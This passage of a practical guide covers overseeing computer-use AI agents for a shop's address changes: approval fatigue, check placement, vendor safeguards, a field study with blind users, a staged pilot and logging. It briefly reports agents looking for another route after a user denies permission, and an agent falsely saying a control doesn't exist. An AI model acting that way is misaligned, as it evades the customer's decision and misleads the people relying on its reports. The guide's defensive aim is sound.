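More approval prompts can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that each unnecessary request makes careless approval of the next one more likely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust, so a system that learns from past approvals could learn to ask too rarely. It also notes that agents look for another route after a user denies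 permission. If a customer rejects a change, the harness should therefore block every route to it, including direct requests to the server.

For longer tasks, a single check at the end comes too late. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time, including the time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their errors, intermediate checks shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But these participants knew their job was to look for errors, so customers may pay less attention. The ten-action address task probably needs only one check, just before "Save".

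A clearer review screen can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked agents' work faster with an improved interface and felt more confident in their verdicts. Their confidence rose most when they accepted a bad result.

The shop should therefore measure how many errors people catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output. The shop could show staff 100 confirmation screens, 20 of them with a wrong address. If they catch 16, the catch rate is 80%, enough to make the phone agent profitable in the example. Customers would probably do worse, because real errors are much rarer than one in five and people check less carefully when they seldom find errors.

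### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recommend

The three vendors agree on the main precautions: run the agent in an isolated environment, limit the sites it can reach, and have it ask a person before consequential actions. They differ on how finished they consider their products and when they think the agent should ask.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Generally available, with beta versions on some cloud platforms | Generally available | Preview |
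| Limits on use | No tasks that need perfect precision or sensitive information without human oversight | A person involved in purchases, logged-in work and anything hard to reverse | No critical decisions, sensitive data or serious errors that nobody can correct |
| Confirmation | Before decisions with real consequences, checked before each action in a batch | At the moment of risk, with three levels | When the model's response flags an action, plus the developer's own rules |
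| Screen | 1280×800 or 1366×768 for web applications, and nothing above 1920×1080 | 1440×900 or 1600×900 when shrinking screenshots | A consistent interface, because layout changes can confuse the model |

OpenAI's three levels depend on the action. The user has to take over for the last step of a password change. The agent has to ask immediately before it deletes data, pays or submits something on the user's behalf. Permission in the original request can be enough for the agent to log in to a site the user asked it to visit.

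For an address change, OpenAI's and Google's advice leads to nearly the same procedure, in which the agent can ask the customer just one question, right before clicking "Save". OpenAI counts typing personal details into a form as transmitting them, but a customer who writes out the new address and asks the agent to save it has already approved that. Google's sample instructions have the agent fill in the whole form and stop before the final button.

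Google's sample instructions also require confirmation before the agent logs in or accepts a cookie banner. A customer whose task involves both would have to answer three questions instead of one. The extra questions make the process safer if the customer answers each one carefully, but they take attention away from the one that matters most. The shop can avoid them by starting the agent in a session where the customer has already logged in and responded to the cookie banner.

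Developers also publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from early 2025, describes safeguards that include refusal of high-risk tasks, confirmation before critical actions and active monitoring. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, from October 2025, relies on safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the underlying general model, and further testing by Google's own teams. Google now lists that computer-use model as legacy. Such evaluations can inform the choice of model, but they can't replace testing whether the agent changes the right address on a narrow page.

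### What three weeks of everyday use revealed

In everyday use, people give an agent their own tasks instead of ones an evaluator chose for a test. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave an agent to eight blind people who use screen readers, which turn the contents of a screen into speech or braille. Over three weeks, the participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications on their own computers. The agent used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and received both a screenshot and a structured list of controls.

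GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands, partly completed 34.3% and failed 13.2%. Its completion rate ranged from 35% in OneNote to 65% in Calculator. The overall completion rate is close to the 57.6% that GPT-5 averaged on OSWorld in the repeated-execution study, although the tasks and harnesses differ.

Some of the failures in the recordings are also relevant to layouts. In 21.4% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent didn't find a control that it could reach only through another menu or dialog. For example, it could set Word's margins to "Narrow", but when a participant asked for custom margins, it wrongly reported that the option didn't exist. In another 17.1%, it followed a procedure it had learned instead of using what was on the screen. For example, it looked for Word's comment button under "Review", where it is in Microsoft's instructions, but in this version the button was under "Home".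 A redesign of the shop's account page could cause the same mistake.

Some interview participants never gave the agent tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents. After failures with advanced formatting in Word, some also stopped trying similar tasks in OneNote. Success rates don't count the tasks users avoid, so an agent can appear to improve when users stop giving it hard ones. Suppose 60 of every 100 requests are easy and succeed 90% of the time, while the other 40 are hard and succeed 50% of the time. The overall success rate is 74%, but it rises to 90% if users stop making the hard requests.

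Participants also wanted less than full automation. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Others wanted the agent to explain a screen, find a hidden control or describe what had changed, and then let them continue themselves. The shop could offer this partial help on phones instead of withholding the agent altogether. For example, the agent could open the address form and let the customer fill it in and save it.

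The 52.5% figure doesn't generalise far. The reported 95% confidence interval of 49.8% to 55.3% treats the commands as independent, although they came from eight people and covered only 304 distinct requests. The participants all used English and Windows desktop applications, and the researchers encouraged them to issue at least ten commands a day. The study didn't include websites or phones, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5. The kinds of failure and the effect of avoided tasks are more likely to generalise than the percentages.

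### A staged pilot

A pilot lets the shop learn from real requests while limiting how many customers a failure can affect.

1. The agent handles copies of real requests in test accounts, while staff make the actual changes. The shop compares the two results.
2. Staff use the agent for requests that arrive by phone or email, and approve every change. The shop plants a few errors to see whether they notice.
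3. The agent handles 1,000 requests from desktop customers, who confirm each change. The shop compares the saved data with every request and checks for side effects.
4. The shop opens the agent to more customers, one configuration at a time, and keeps checking a random sample.

Before the third stage begins, the shop should write down its rule for pausing. If customers catch 80% of silent failures, as in the example, about four of the 1,000 desktop requests will still fail silently. If the rule is to pause at nine silent failures, there is only about a 2% chance of stopping a pilot that is going to plan. If customers caught nothing, there would be about 20 silent failures, and the shop would almost certainly pause. A single serious incident, such as a change to another customer's account, should stop the pilot immediately.

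Staff need a way to switch off one configuration without affecting the others, and customers need a way to cancel a run and make the change themselves.

### What to record in use

Google recommends logging prompts, screenshots, the actions the model suggests, its safety responses and the actions the harness carries out. To trace a failure to a particular screen, the shop also needs:

- the versions of the model, harness, browser and operating system
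- the viewport, display scaling, orientation, theme and language, with any change during the run
- each confirmation, the customer's answer and how long it took
- undone changes, repeated requests, cancelled runs and complaints.

Approval times can reveal fatigue. If the typical approval takes six seconds in the first month and one second in the third, many customers have probably stopped reading the address. A customer who undoes a change or asks for it again may have found a silent failure. But some customers never notice such failures, so the shop still has to compare a random sample of requests with the saved data.

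Because screenshots show customers' names and addresses, the shop should restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed period. Kodandaram and colleagues removed identifying details from their logs before analysing them.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the combination of model, harness, page and device that produced it. The shop should repeat part or all of the test when any of them changes.

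| Change | What may break | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Any part of the agent's behaviour | Calibration and the full grid |
| New harness or tool version | Coordinates, image size, batching, confirmations | Calibration in all 13 configurations, then whole tasks |
| Operating system or browser update | Scaling, fonts, keyboard, permission prompts | Calibration and a few tasks on the affected devices |
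| Redesign of the site or app | Breakpoints, menus, labels | Steps and tasks on the changed pages, on both sides of each breakpoint |
| New device or window size | A layout that nobody has tested | A paired test against the nearest tested configuration |
| New kinds of request | The match between the test and real use | New tasks drawn from the logs |

The shop can't always choose when to change models. Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration* notes that OpenAI shut down its computer-use-preview model on 23 July 2026. The shop should therefore keep its test accounts and checks working, so that it can test a replacement before the old model is shut down.

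A new model can also force a change of harness. On Anthropic's platform, Claude 5.5 and later models accept only the newest version of the computer-use tool, which can return several actions in one response and enables zoom by default. An old harness that asks for confirmation once per response could run all of those actions after a single confirmation, including the click on "Save".

The shop can still test the two changes separately, because Claude Opus 5 works with both the old and the new tool. The shop can first move Opus 5 to the new tool and test, then switch to Opus 5.5 and test again.

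Some changes arrive without notice, such as a browser update on customers' phones or a new banner from the marketing team. To catch them, the shop can run the calibration page and ten tasks every night in its most common configurations. Ten tasks can reveal only a large drop in the success rate, but a misplaced click or a hidden "Save" button usually causes one. If the logs show customers using a viewport that the grid doesn't cover, the harness should hand those requests to staff until the shop has tested that viewport.
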